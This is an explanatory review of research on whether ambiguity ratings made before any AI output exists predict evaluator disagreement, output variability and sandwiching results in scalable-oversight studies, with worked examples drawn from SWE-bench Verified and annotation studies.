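# Do ambiguity ratings made before any output exists predict how hard AI work will be to judge?

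## What is being predicted, and from what?

An instruction is ambiguous when informed people could hold different readings, or plausible interpretations, of what it asks for. Ambiguity matters in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, because much of the work people want from such systems is open-ended, such as summarising, planning and giving advice. The grade this work receives may depend on what the grader thought the instruction meant. People can rate an instruction's ambiguity before any system attempts it. If those ratings predict how hard the results will be to judge, researchers could sort or repair their tasks before paying for judgments.

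### One task, from instruction to verdict

Suppose someone in an office is asked, "Write the summary and send it to the team." The summary could cover this morning's meeting or the report that the meeting discussed. The team could be the five people on the project or the whole department of forty. "Send" could mean email it now or, in a cautious office, circulate a draft for approval. Together these make eight possible readings, though a colleague who was in the meeting would rule out most of them.

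A pre-output ambiguity score is a number or grade for a task's ambiguity, fixed before anyone sees a model output for that task. For example, suppose three people see only the instruction and rate the request from 1 (only one sensible reading) to 5 (several equally sensible readings). They give it 3, 4 and 4, and the researcher records the median, 4, as the score.

The next day a language model writes half a page on the meeting and emails it to the five project members. Two evaluators grade the result (an evaluator can be a person or a model). One passes it because it is accurate, short and sent to the right people. The other fails it because she thought the instruction asked for a summary of the report, which the email never mentions. Both understood the email, but they could study it for another hour and still disagree, because their dispute is about what the instruction meant.

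### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) formally define ambiguity in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. Let $H$ be the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and $H^*$ the set of solutions that are actually acceptable. The task is ambiguous if $H$ contains all of $H^*$ and at least one other solution. An email to all forty people in the department meets the office request as worded, so it is in $H$, but if the requester meant the project team, it is not in $H^*$. A task can therefore have many answers without being ambiguous. "Name any prime number above 100" has infinitely many solutions, but all of them are acceptable, so $H$ and $H^*$ are the same.

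Kobalczyk and colleagues are concerned with underspecification, where a task is ambiguous because it leaves out information needed to determine what is wanted. Wording can also make a task ambiguous when no information is missing. For example, "Call the customers who complained on Friday" includes the day, but the reader still has to decide whether Friday is when the customers complained or when to call them.

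How hard a task is to do differs from how hard its output is to judge. A request for a machine-checkable proof of a precisely stated theorem has one reading, and a proof checker can judge the result quickly, but a professional mathematician may be unable to produce it. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, makes a similar point with the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but the win or loss at the end is an exact signal, so the finished game is trivial to judge.

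So judging difficulty, meaning how hard it is to reach a correct and shared verdict on an output, depends partly on what evaluators have in front of them and how long they get. For example, whether the captain in a 5,000-word story ever gives his first name is a clear question that anyone who reads the story can answer, but an evaluator with five minutes cannot safely confirm a "no". An ambiguous task can also yield an output that is easy to judge. If the model had sent the team a blank email, both evaluators would have failed it on any of the eight readings. An ambiguity score can therefore at best change our estimate of how likely an output is to be hard to judge.

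In real projects these properties tend to occur together. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, study people who describe software in ordinary language and leave the coding to a model. They distinguish a "specification gap" (users lack the knowledge or time to spell out what they want) from a "verification gap" (the finished work is too complex for users to check). A large software request can easily create both gaps. If ambiguous tasks also tend to be large, size alone could explain a correlation between ambiguity scores and judging difficulty.

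### Evaluator disagreement and how to count it

If ambiguity makes work harder to judge, evaluators should disagree more about outputs from tasks with high ambiguity scores. Evaluator disagreement is the spread of verdicts that different evaluators give to the same output. In the office email example, evaluators could disagree if each grades against a different interpretation of the task. But if everyone in the office takes "the team" to mean the same five people, they may agree perfectly on a task that an outsider would call highly ambiguous.

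Counting matches is the obvious measure, but two evaluators who guess will also match some of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and match on 70. One of them uses "statement" for 30% of the utterances, the other for 40%. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would both have said "statement" 12% of the time and both "request" 42% of the time, a chance agreement of 54%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved:

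$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

where $A_o$ is observed and $A_e$ expected agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more evaluators. It measures agreement on an item as the share of evaluator pairs whose verdicts match, so a 2–1 split among three evaluators scores one pair out of three, or 0.33. It estimates chance agreement from all the evaluators' pooled verdicts.

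Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It takes any number of evaluators, tolerates missing verdicts, and on a graded scale can treat a 2 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example of how raw percent agreement can mislead. Two observers judge ten items yes or no and match on six. Of their 20 judgments, 14 are one answer and 6 the other, so chance alone would produce mismatches about 44% of the time. They mismatched 40% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.095, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

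Which agreement coefficient fits depends on the study's design. According to Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, Cohen's kappa suits two fixed evaluators who put every item into unordered categories, Fleiss' kappa suits panels with the same number of verdicts on each item, and alpha covers graded scales and missing data. Caban also objects to calling a kappa above 0.61 "substantial" and one above 0.41 "moderate". Those labels come from behavioural science and have no special authority for AI evaluation. A more basic problem is that 26 of the 55 evaluation papers Caban surveyed, a purposive sample, report no chance-corrected agreement.

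Each of these coefficients describes a whole set of items, but an ambiguity score describes a single task. To test the score, a researcher can either compute the share of agreeing pairs for each task, or group tasks by score and compute a coefficient for each group.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can mislead when groups of tasks have different pass rates. Artstein and Poesio describe a domain in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people labelling at random in that proportion would match on 90.5% of items, so an observed match rate of 90% is worse than chance. If evaluators pass almost every output on the clear tasks and about half on the ambiguous ones, kappa could be lower for the clear tasks even though evaluators matched more often there. The hypothesis would then seem to fail because of how kappa is calculated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety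 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), in which language models grade safety, reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures for this reason, and comparisons between ambiguity groups should too.

High agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. A disagreement figure therefore measures only one part of judging difficulty, how hard it is to reach a shared verdict. Measuring how hard it is to reach a correct one requires an outside standard.

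### Output variability

Output variability is how much repeated attempts at one task differ in substance. It is very low if ten runs email the same meeting summary to the same five people in different words, and high if some runs choose the meeting and others the report. The hypothesis is that variability rises with the ambiguity score, because when the task doesn't make clear which reading is intended, a model may choose a different one each time.

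There is a decent reason to doubt this. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a common style of training pulls a model towards the average user's preferences, which works unless a user wants something else. A model with a strong default could send the meeting summary ten times out of ten. Its outputs would look uniform, but all of them would be wrong for a requester who wanted the report.

### Sandwiching

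The last outcome comes from sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts, with assistance, supervise a model that is better at the task than they are but worse than experts. The researcher looks for ways to help the non-experts reproduce the experts' judgments, which serve as the standard of correctness. Cotra proposed sandwiching for what she calls "fuzzy" tasks, such as health advice, where no simple automatic signal measures how well a model has done.

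In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the roles of non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, and they may not consult the experts or their writing. The model has most of what the task needs but does not reliably use it. The experts take part only at the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

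Two numbers summarise the result. The sandwiching gain is the non-experts' accuracy with assistance minus their accuracy without it. The gap recovered divides that gain by the distance between experts and unassisted non-experts. In Bowman and colleagues' trial with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% when they could chat with a language model, against a published estimate of 90.0% for experts:

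$$\text{gain} = 75.4 - 57.2 = 18.2 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{gap recovered} = \frac{18.2}{90.0 - 57.2} \approx 0.55$$

The second measure follows the "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. It equals 0 when assistance adds nothing and 1 when assistance closes the whole gap.

The hypothesis is that an assistant helps non-experts less on tasks with higher ambiguity scores, because it can supply facts they lack but has no special knowledge of what the requester meant. But a good assistant might help most on the most ambiguous tasks, by laying out the possible readings of the instruction.

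The gain can also shrink while the share of the gap recovered barely changes. On a set of ambiguous questions, for example, even experts might match the official answer only 70% of the time, while non-experts score 57% alone and 64% with help. The gain would fall from 18 points to 7, but the share of the gap recovered would be 7/13, or 54%, almost the same as before. Assistance would work about as well as before, but there would be a smaller gap to recover. A study that reported only the gain would make ambiguity look more damaging to assistance than it was.

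That example assumes an official answer, which an ambiguous task may not have. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by using "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" and treating the answer key as the expert judgment. This made the first trial clean but unlike the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind. Zhou and colleagues kept the task open-ended. For each of 37 websites, they wrote a detailed requirements document and treated it as the user's true intent. The user opened with something like "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and the score was the share of the hidden requirements that the model's final document satisfied. In the larger runs, language models played both the user and the judge. Stipulating one correct reading gives the evaluator something definite to check, but it also removes much of the disagreement that an ambiguity score is supposed to predict.

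### Prediction and hindsight

No single study appears to test all three hypotheses on the same tasks. For each study, it matters which outcome the researchers measured and whether they fixed their ambiguity measure before seeing any outputs.

The second condition comes from the theory of psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish predictive validity, where the investigator obtains the outcome some time after giving the test, from concurrent validity, where test and outcome come at essentially the same time. In both cases the measure of the outcome has to be independent of the test. Their example is an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who may care a great deal about what the block test predicts. An ambiguity score is in the same position. Its predictive validity is the degree to which it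 forecasts an outcome that somebody measures later and independently. (Its incremental validity is what it adds once the forecast already includes other known predictors, such as the length of the task.)

Suppose the researcher skips the early ratings and asks the evaluators to rate the request's ambiguity while they grade the email. The evaluator who failed the email has just discovered that "the summary" could mean something she had not thought of, so she might well rate the ambiguity a 5. The evaluator who passed it noticed nothing odd and rates it a 2. Tasks on which evaluators disagreed would get high ambiguity ratings because of the disagreement. The ratings could then correlate strongly with disagreement without helping anyone identify the hard-to-judge tasks beforehand.

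Measures that researchers compute from sampled outputs fail the condition in another way. Kobalczyk and colleagues separate a model's uncertainty from a task's ambiguity. If a model gives different answers over twenty runs, the task may be ambiguous, but it may also be too hard for the model, or the model may be making things up. A model asked for a hard but clearly specified proof might produce twenty different wrong arguments. Using this measure to predict output variability is close to circular, because the measure is itself computed from variation in outputs. It may still be a useful warning that evaluators will disagree, and it costs little if the model is inexpensive to run, but it describes a task and a model together. The method that Kobalczyk and colleagues built does too, because although their definition of ambiguity does not depend on any model, they estimate the set of possible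 solutions by sampling candidates from one.

The question also excludes causes that researchers assign after a disagreement. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 when they graded answers for completeness, but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The paper attributes the modest figures to an "ambiguous or subjective component" in those judgments. That may well be right, but careless grading or grades that fall mostly in one category could also produce low values, and the data that suggested the explanation cannot also test it. The ambiguity is also in the grading criteria, not in the task's instructions.

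A model can produce a legitimate pre-output score if it reads only the instruction and rates it without attempting the task. Ratings that people add years later to an old set of tasks are harder to classify. Raters who never see the outputs cannot be swayed by them, but a researcher who already knows which tasks caused trouble could still choose a rating scale, or a cut-off for "ambiguous", that picks out those tasks.

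## How are tasks rated for ambiguity, and do raters agree?

The obvious way to score a task in advance is to show people the instruction and have them rate its ambiguity on a scale. Raters can use what they know about the subject, but a rater who thinks of only one reading will call the task clear, even if a colleague would read it differently.

Human raters are also expensive. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, describe a tool that uses a language model to rate coding tasks. They estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks costs about $100,000 with senior engineers and $5.10 with the tool, including 11 cents for rating the clarity of the instructions. But researchers usually check a model's ratings against human ones, so any doubts about the human ratings also apply to the model's.

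Another option is to write out the possible readings and give each a weight $p_i$, the share of informed people who would adopt it. Suppose 70% of the office would take "the summary" to mean the meeting and 30% the report. The chance that two randomly chosen colleagues hold different readings is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - (0.7^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.42$$

This is close to a direct forecast of evaluator disagreement, and the list also shows which words would cause it. However, someone has to think of the readings and decide when two differ enough to count separately, and the weights will often be guesses.

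Counting features of the text, such as its length or the number of vague words like "appropriate", is cheap and perfectly repeatable. It doesn't seem to work very well. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) compares coding tasks that human raters had called underspecified with tasks they had called clear. The underspecified Python tasks had shorter descriptions, averaging 156 words against 202. But single characteristics like word count separated bad tasks from good ones with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random bad task above a random good one, so 0.50 is guessing.)

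Raters can also work through a checklist. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two authors marked which kinds of information each of 500 bug reports contained, such as a summary or the name of the faulty file. Their median agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57, higher than people have reached when rating overall clarity. But a report can contain every item on the checklist and still be read in two ways.

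### The SWE-bench Verified ratings

The best-documented human ratings come from SWE-bench, a collection of coding tasks taken from public software projects. Each task gives a model an "issue", which is a user's bug report or change request. The model edits the code, and hidden tests determine whether the edit passes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers rating each one. They had to imagine being an experienced engineer who could see the issue and the code but could not ask for clarification. They then rated how well the issue was specified:

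- 0: it is clear what a successful solution requires.
- 1: there are some blanks to fill in, but there is a sensible interpretation.
- 2: the issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like.
- 3: it is almost impossible to understand the request without more information.

The developers rated the issues without seeing any model's attempt, so the ratings qualify as pre-output ambiguity scores.

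OpenAI treated ratings of 2 and 3 as severe and labeled each task with the highest of its three ratings. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks were underspecified. OpenAI used the highest rating because a rater can easily miss a problem, and it wanted to be confident in the tasks it kept for its benchmark, even if that meant losing some good ones.

The scale measures missing information better than it measures whether an issue can be read in more than one way. In one issue, a user complains that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its "copy" parameter, then asks whether they are missing something. A developer could make the parameter work or, as the project's developers did, decide that it is obsolete and add a warning. A rater who took the issue for a plain bug report could reasonably give it a 0 without noticing the second option.

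Agreement between raters was poor. Oliva and colleagues grouped the ratings into clear (0 or 1) and underspecified (2 or 3) and calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 (0.21 elsewhere in the paper), well below the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for usable labels.

Oliva and colleagues did not agree with each other much more than the contractors did, so haste probably doesn't explain the contractors' disagreement. The team of seven software engineering researchers spent a week calibrating on OpenAI's published ratings, with daily meetings to settle conflicts, and then rated 840 new tasks over seven weeks. Their weekly alpha for clarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.46.

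### What changes if the majority decides

With agreement this low, the number of tasks counted as underspecified depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. OpenAI's 38.3% counts every task that at least one rater flagged, about 651 in all. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only the tasks on which all three raters agreed. Its counts imply that all three rated 61 tasks underspecified and about 1,049 clear, which leaves roughly 590 on which they split.

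We can use alpha to estimate roughly how many of those had two votes for "underspecified". When three raters split, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 23% of pairs disagreed across all 1,699 tasks. For alpha to be 0.24, the disagreement expected by chance must be about 30%, since $1 - 0.23/0.30 \approx 0.24$. With two categories, chance disagreement is about $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of individual ratings that were "underspecified". So $p$ is about 0.19, or about 950 of the 5,097 ratings.

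The 61 unanimous tasks account for 183 of those. The other 770 or so must belong to the 590 split tasks. Each split task has one or two, so about 180 tasks had two. If alpha is 0.21 instead, about 135 did.

| Rule for calling a task underspecified | Tasks | Share of 1,699 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater of three | 651 | 38% |
| At least two raters | about 200–240 | 12–14% |
| All three raters | 61 | 4% |

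Around two thirds of the tasks that OpenAI labelled underspecified got that label from a single rater. The same ratings can therefore make underspecified tasks look common or rare, depending on how they are combined.

It isn't obvious that the majority is the better rule. If one rater spots a second reading that the other two missed, the task really is ambiguous, and a vote would hide it. But the highest-rating rule also lets one careless rater decide. For predicting judging difficulty, the average of the three ratings is probably a better choice than either, because it keeps the difference between a task with one flag and a task with three. (An average of three noisy ratings is still noisy, and a later section deals with how to correct for that.)

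### Language models as raters

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (*SWE-rebench V2*, 2026) wanted to filter a much larger collection of coding tasks automatically, so they tested language models against OpenAI's highest-rating labels. With a prompt adapted from OpenAI's instructions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.24 and an accuracy of 0.68.

Precision is the share of the model's flags that match the label, and recall is the share of labelled tasks that the model flags. The paper doesn't say which class counts as positive, but its published accuracy of 0.68 shows that it is "underspecified", the label on 38.3% of tasks. With that class as positive, a recall of 0.24 means the model correctly flags $0.24 \times 38.3 = 9.2\%$ of all tasks and misses 29.1%. At a precision of 0.75, it wrongly flags another 3.1%. Its accuracy would then be $100 -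 3.1 - 29.1 = 67.8\%$, which matches the published figure. If "well-specified" were the positive class, accuracy would be about 48%.

The same check works for six of the eight model configurations in that comparison. For the other two, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.1, the published accuracies are about five or six points lower than their precision and recall imply. Treating "well-specified" as the positive class would make the mismatch larger for both.

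gpt-oss-120b identified about 156 of the 651 underspecified tasks. It also flagged about 52 tasks that no human rater had flagged. Labeling every task clear would have been right 62% of the time, so the model's 68% accuracy is a small improvement.

The model's recall of 0.24 is low partly because of the labels, which made a score near 1 unrealistic. Most of the labels rest on one person's rating, so even a model that reproduced the human majority perfectly would have a recall of only 0.30 to 0.37. By the same calculation, a typical individual rater flagged just under half of the 651 tasks, even though the rater's own flags helped to create the labels.

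The prompt also made a large difference. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 12% of tasks with the basic prompt. After GPT 5.2 rewrote the instructions to include more advice, the share rose to about 23%, and recall rose to 0.40. When Badertdinov and colleagues showed the model the original fix and its tests along with the issue, it flagged only about 5%. Hindsight is one plausible explanation, since an issue looks clearer once you know the answer. Whatever the cause, a rater who has seen a reference solution has information that someone about to attempt the task lacks.

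Combining models helped a little. Averaging three models' scores gave a recall of 0.31 and a precision of 0.73, while a "consensus" rule gave 0.06 and 0.88. The consensus figures only make sense if a task was flagged only when all three models flagged it. But the paper describes the filter as keeping a task only when all three models found it adequate, which would flag far more tasks. The recall of 0.06 therefore probably understates what the filter caught.

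### Why SPICE reports 87.3%

Oliva and colleagues report that their tool, SPICE, matched human clarity labels on 87.3% of 110 tasks. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested the SPICE prompt themselves, it had an accuracy of 0.66 and a recall of 0.34.

Most of the gap could come from the labels. Oliva and colleagues used the majority of the three human ratings, reasoning that SPICE also takes a majority vote over three runs. Under that rule only about 12–14% of the full set is underspecified, so a rater who always answered "clear" would be right 86–88% of the time. The paper doesn't say how many of the 110 tasks had an underspecified label. The sample took up to ten tasks from each software project, so its proportion could differ from that of the full set. Still, 87.3% is no evidence that SPICE can find ambiguous tasks unless we know that figure. (The underlying models differed as well. SPICE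 got its best result with GPT-4o mini.)

Oliva and colleagues also had people review 48 of the tool's labels, and this time the reviewers judged 93.5% of the clarity labels correct. But they saw each label and the model's reasons for it before saying whether they agreed. People often disagree about clarity, so a persuasive explanation could easily have led them to accept the label.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* shows how misleading accuracy can be here. Its Python test set contains 300 tasks on which all three human raters agreed, and only 18 are underspecified. The published scores imply the following results for SPICE, for a plain prompt, and for ExLabel, the paper's own tool, which learns from past human ratings:

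| Method and model | Underspecified tasks found, of 18 | Clear tasks wrongly flagged, of 282 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "clear" | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 96% |
| ExLabel, Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 5 | 96% |
| SPICE, Qwen3.8-27B | 14 | 21 | 92% |
| SPICE, GPT-5.6 Luna | 18 | 81 | 73% |

SPICE with GPT-5.6 Luna found every underspecified task, but it also raised 81 false alarms, which gave it the worst accuracy in the table. Those false alarms would be a nuisance to someone deciding which instructions to reread, but anyone who deleted every flagged task would lose 81 adequately specified ones, which is a serious loss. The test set also contains only the easier cases, because it excludes every task on which the human raters disagreed.

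### Errors that all three raters made

Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reviewed the tasks on which OpenAI's raters had agreed, looking for issues rated clear although key information was available only through an external link. OpenAI's criteria exclude linked material, so these issues should not have been rated clear. In one example, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib asks what the parameters "False, 1" are, but the code is in a linked image, so a model without internet access cannot determine what the user is asking about.

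The review removed 34 tasks, about 3% of those with unanimous labels, including any on which the two reviewers could not agree. The reviewers looked for one known mistake and did not check the roughly 590 split tasks, so this figure does not estimate the overall error rate. An agreement coefficient cannot detect this mistake, because all three raters made it.

The Matplotlib example also shows that a clarity rating depends on what the reader can access. The issue may be perfectly clear to a person who can open the link in a browser. If the evaluators can open it but the model cannot, a single rating cannot describe how clear the task is for both.

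### Ambiguous to whom?

OpenAI asked its raters whether they would know what to do, given an issue. It could instead have asked them whether competent developers would understand the issue in the same way.

The legal scholars Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani studied this difference in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). Someone who calls a statute ambiguous might mean that they are unsure how to read it. Or they might mean that readers as a group would disagree, however certain each of them is, as the abstract puts it in the version quoted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). If two developers each saw one obvious way to fix the "copy" parameter, but not the same way, the issue would be ambiguous only in the group sense.

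Farnsworth and his co-authors asked nearly 1,000 law students about the ambiguity of statutes in two ways. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, students' answers leaned strongly towards their policy preferences when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous in their own minds, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers of English would read the text the same way. A follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011), again found that asking about ordinary readers reduced the effect of preferences.

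Raters' political views may have little effect on their ambiguity ratings for coding tasks, but could matter more for requests to summarise a political debate or give medical advice. More generally, raters' own knowledge or habits may make one reading seem obvious. Asking them how other people would read the task might help, although people can be bad at imagining how others will misunderstand something.

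When raters are asked how others would interpret a task, only reasonable interpretations should count. Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, argues that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. The usual legal test is whether a text has more than one reasonable interpretation, and a misreading of a clear sentence is not a reasonable interpretation.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use a question of this kind to rate a related property, which is whether a coding task's tests require details that the instructions leave open. Two models assess whether every reasonable fix by competent developers who had read the instructions but not the tests would pass. They also list each requirement in the tests and classify it as specified by the instructions, implied by convention, or left open.

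On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.61. This is far above the alpha of OpenAI's human raters, but the difference can't be credited to the wording alone, because the raters were models and could check the tests for specific demands. To test part of the wording directly, Aggarwal and Hu replaced the detailed instructions with one paragraph that left the four points of the scale undefined. Each model then gave the same score as before on only about two thirds of tasks, compared with about 90% when the full instructions were rerun.

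Ratings that answer different questions may not be interchangeable, even when they all seem to measure a task's quality. *PAIChecker* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the code change attached to an issue matches what the issue requests. Of 644 tasks screened by both SPICE and PAIChecker, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. Two unrelated tools flagging at those rates would both flag about 62 tasks by chance.

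An easy precaution is to have human raters write down what they think a task requires before they rate it. If two raters both give a task a 0 but describe different solutions, the researcher has found an ambiguity that neither rating shows.

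## Do evaluators disagree more on tasks rated ambiguous?

An ambiguous instruction makes evaluators disagree only when they interpret it differently and the output satisfies some interpretations but not others. Suppose half of the evaluators take "the summary" to mean a summary of the meeting, half take it to mean a summary of the report, and the model summarises the meeting. If everyone grades carefully, half pass the output and half fail it, so two evaluators picked at random disagree 50% of the time. If 90% think of the meeting instead, a random pair includes one person with each interpretation, and therefore disagrees, $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. If the model summarises both the meeting and the report, nobody has a reason to fail the output, so there is no disagreement even though the instruction is just as ambiguous.

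In general, if $s$ is the share of evaluators whose reading the output satisfies, the chance that a random pair disagrees is

$$D = 2s(1-s)$$

This peaks at 50%, when the output satisfies exactly half of the evaluators.

| How evaluators read the task | Readings the output satisfies | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, 50% each | One | 50% |
| Two readings, 90% and 10% | The popular one | 18% |
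| Two readings, 50% each | Both | 0% |
| Eight readings, one at 93% and seven at 1% | The popular one | 13% |
| Four readings, 25% each | One | 37.5% |

How much evaluators disagree depends on how evenly they split over the particular output, so the number of ways to read a task is a weak predictor of disagreement. A task with eight readings can cause about a quarter as much disagreement as a task with two. Even when evaluators are evenly divided among four readings, the task can cause less disagreement than one with two readings.

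The chance that two colleagues hold different readings, given earlier as $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, is an upper bound on $D$. $D$ equals this bound when there are two readings and the output satisfies only one of them. With four equally common readings, the bound is 75%, but pass-or-fail verdicts can differ in at most half of the pairs.

Evaluators also make mistakes, which can look like ambiguity and can make the effect of real ambiguity harder to see. If each evaluator gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a random pair will disagree on 18% of perfectly clear tasks. Evaluators who make no mistakes but whose readings of a task split 90–10 will disagree just as often. If the readings split 90–10 and the evaluators also make those mistakes, they will disagree about 30% of the time, so ambiguity adds 12 points rather than the 18 it would add without mistakes.

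Evaluators who notice both readings of an ambiguous task may pass an output that satisfies either one. An obvious ambiguity could therefore cause less disagreement than one that is easy to miss.

The most direct test would have one group of people rate instructions for ambiguity and another group grade the outputs, then compare how much the graders disagree at each ambiguity level. None of the studies below does this. In the prospective studies, researchers fixed a predictor before they saw the verdicts. In the retrospective studies, they inferred ambiguity from disagreement that had already happened. In the interventional studies, they made a task clearer and measured what changed.

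### Predicting disagreement from the text

Software engineers have long worried that a client and a developer can sign the same requirement and mean different things by it. Yang, Willis and de Roeck (2010), in *Automatic Detection of Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements*, describe software that looks for "nocuous" ambiguities, which different readers are likely to interpret differently. An innocuous ambiguity has several possible readings, but everyone settles on the same one.

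A follow-up study, *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011), shows how large the difference can be. It used 200 passages from 11 requirements documents, each containing a pronoun, such as "it" or "their", that could refer to at least two things. For each pronoun, at least 13 of the 38 computing professionals in the study said what it referred to.

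In one sentence, a prototype exists for a process and "it" will be examined for reuse. All 13 readers thought "it" meant the prototype. In another, a schema models the system's behaviour when "it" is in manual override mode. Seven readers thought "it" meant the schema and six thought it meant the system behaviour, so 42 of the 78 pairs of readers (54%) disagreed. A rater who only counted possible readings would have flagged both sentences as ambiguous.

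Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier on linguistic clues that make a reader favour one candidate. They report that it found most of the nocuous cases and was more precise than a baseline, at least at some thresholds for how much disagreement counts as a problem. This evidence is prospective because the classifier can assess a new sentence from its text alone. But the classifier predicts disagreement about what a pronoun means. Two engineers who read a requirement differently might still both accept the finished software, just as both camps in the office would accept an email that covered the meeting and the report.

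The study also suggests a way to measure what share of people hold each reading. Yang and colleagues asked people what the sentence meant, not whether it was ambiguous, and calculated the split from their answers. But this method requires a panel of readers for every sentence.

Readers can disagree about conditionals as well as pronouns. For example, "if the sensor fails, the pump stops" may or may not mean that the pump keeps running otherwise. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 people who work with requirements about 12 conditional clauses and found that their interpretations differed. This descriptive survey shows that readers disagree about ordinary wording, but it does not test a way to predict when they will.

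Simple features of the text predict disagreement much less well. The best evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which used 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three authors and 13 language models answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned taxes. They all followed the same written instructions, called a codebook. Here the codebook is the instruction and the text is what evaluators judge.

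The appendix tests whether six features of a text predict disagreement about it: length, rare words, hedging words, pronouns with several possible referents, negation, and defects such as typos. This counts as a prospective test because the features come from the text alone, so the verdicts could not have influenced them. Only length had a statistically significant association with disagreement, and only for the human coders.

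Nakamura and colleagues suspect that ambiguity depends on how a text relates to the coding rule. Under one of their codebooks, coders judge whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. They have to decide whether routine thanks and praise qualify, and counting hedging words would not reveal that problem.

The regressions also compare texts only with others from the same study, so they leave out differences between codebooks, which were large. The human coders agreed on 99% of judgments about negative campaigning but only 53% of judgments about emotive rhetoric, about what coin flips would give. If someone had rated the 14 codebooks for ambiguity in advance, the study would have come close to the most direct test of whether ambiguity ratings predict disagreement, though 14 codebooks, each on a different topic, would be a small sample.

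Such a test would need to report raw agreement as well, because "yes" answers were much rarer for some codebooks than for others. The coders had a higher Krippendorff's alpha on gun control (0.41) than on commercial issues (0.37), even though they agreed less often on gun control (72% of judgments, compared with 90%).

### Using one group's disagreement to predict another's

The main result in Nakamura and colleagues' study is that models disagree more on the texts that people also disagree about. The study measured disagreement among the 13 models with $2p(1-p)$, the same formula as $D$ above, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. A random pair of models disagreed about 8% of the time when the three human coders were unanimous, and about 24–25% of the time when the coders split, which happened on 395 of the 1,400 texts.

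This is retrospective evidence about ambiguity scores, because texts were classed as ambiguous according to how much the human coders disagreed about them. It does suggest that the disagreement comes from something the coders share, not just random carelessness. But a long or complicated text could be difficult for both people and models without being ambiguous.

Results from subject specialists make ambiguity a somewhat more plausible explanation. Two political scientists coded 20 texts from one of the studies, and three others coded 20 from another. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time where the models agreed least. If the hard texts had merely required background knowledge, the specialists should have agreed on them more often. With so few specialists and texts, though, these percentages are imprecise.

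Nakamura and colleagues also preregistered a test with 165 crowd workers. For each study, they had the workers code the ten texts with the most disagreement among models and the ten with the least. Pairs of workers disagreed 38% of the time on the high-disagreement texts and 24% of the time on the low-disagreement texts.

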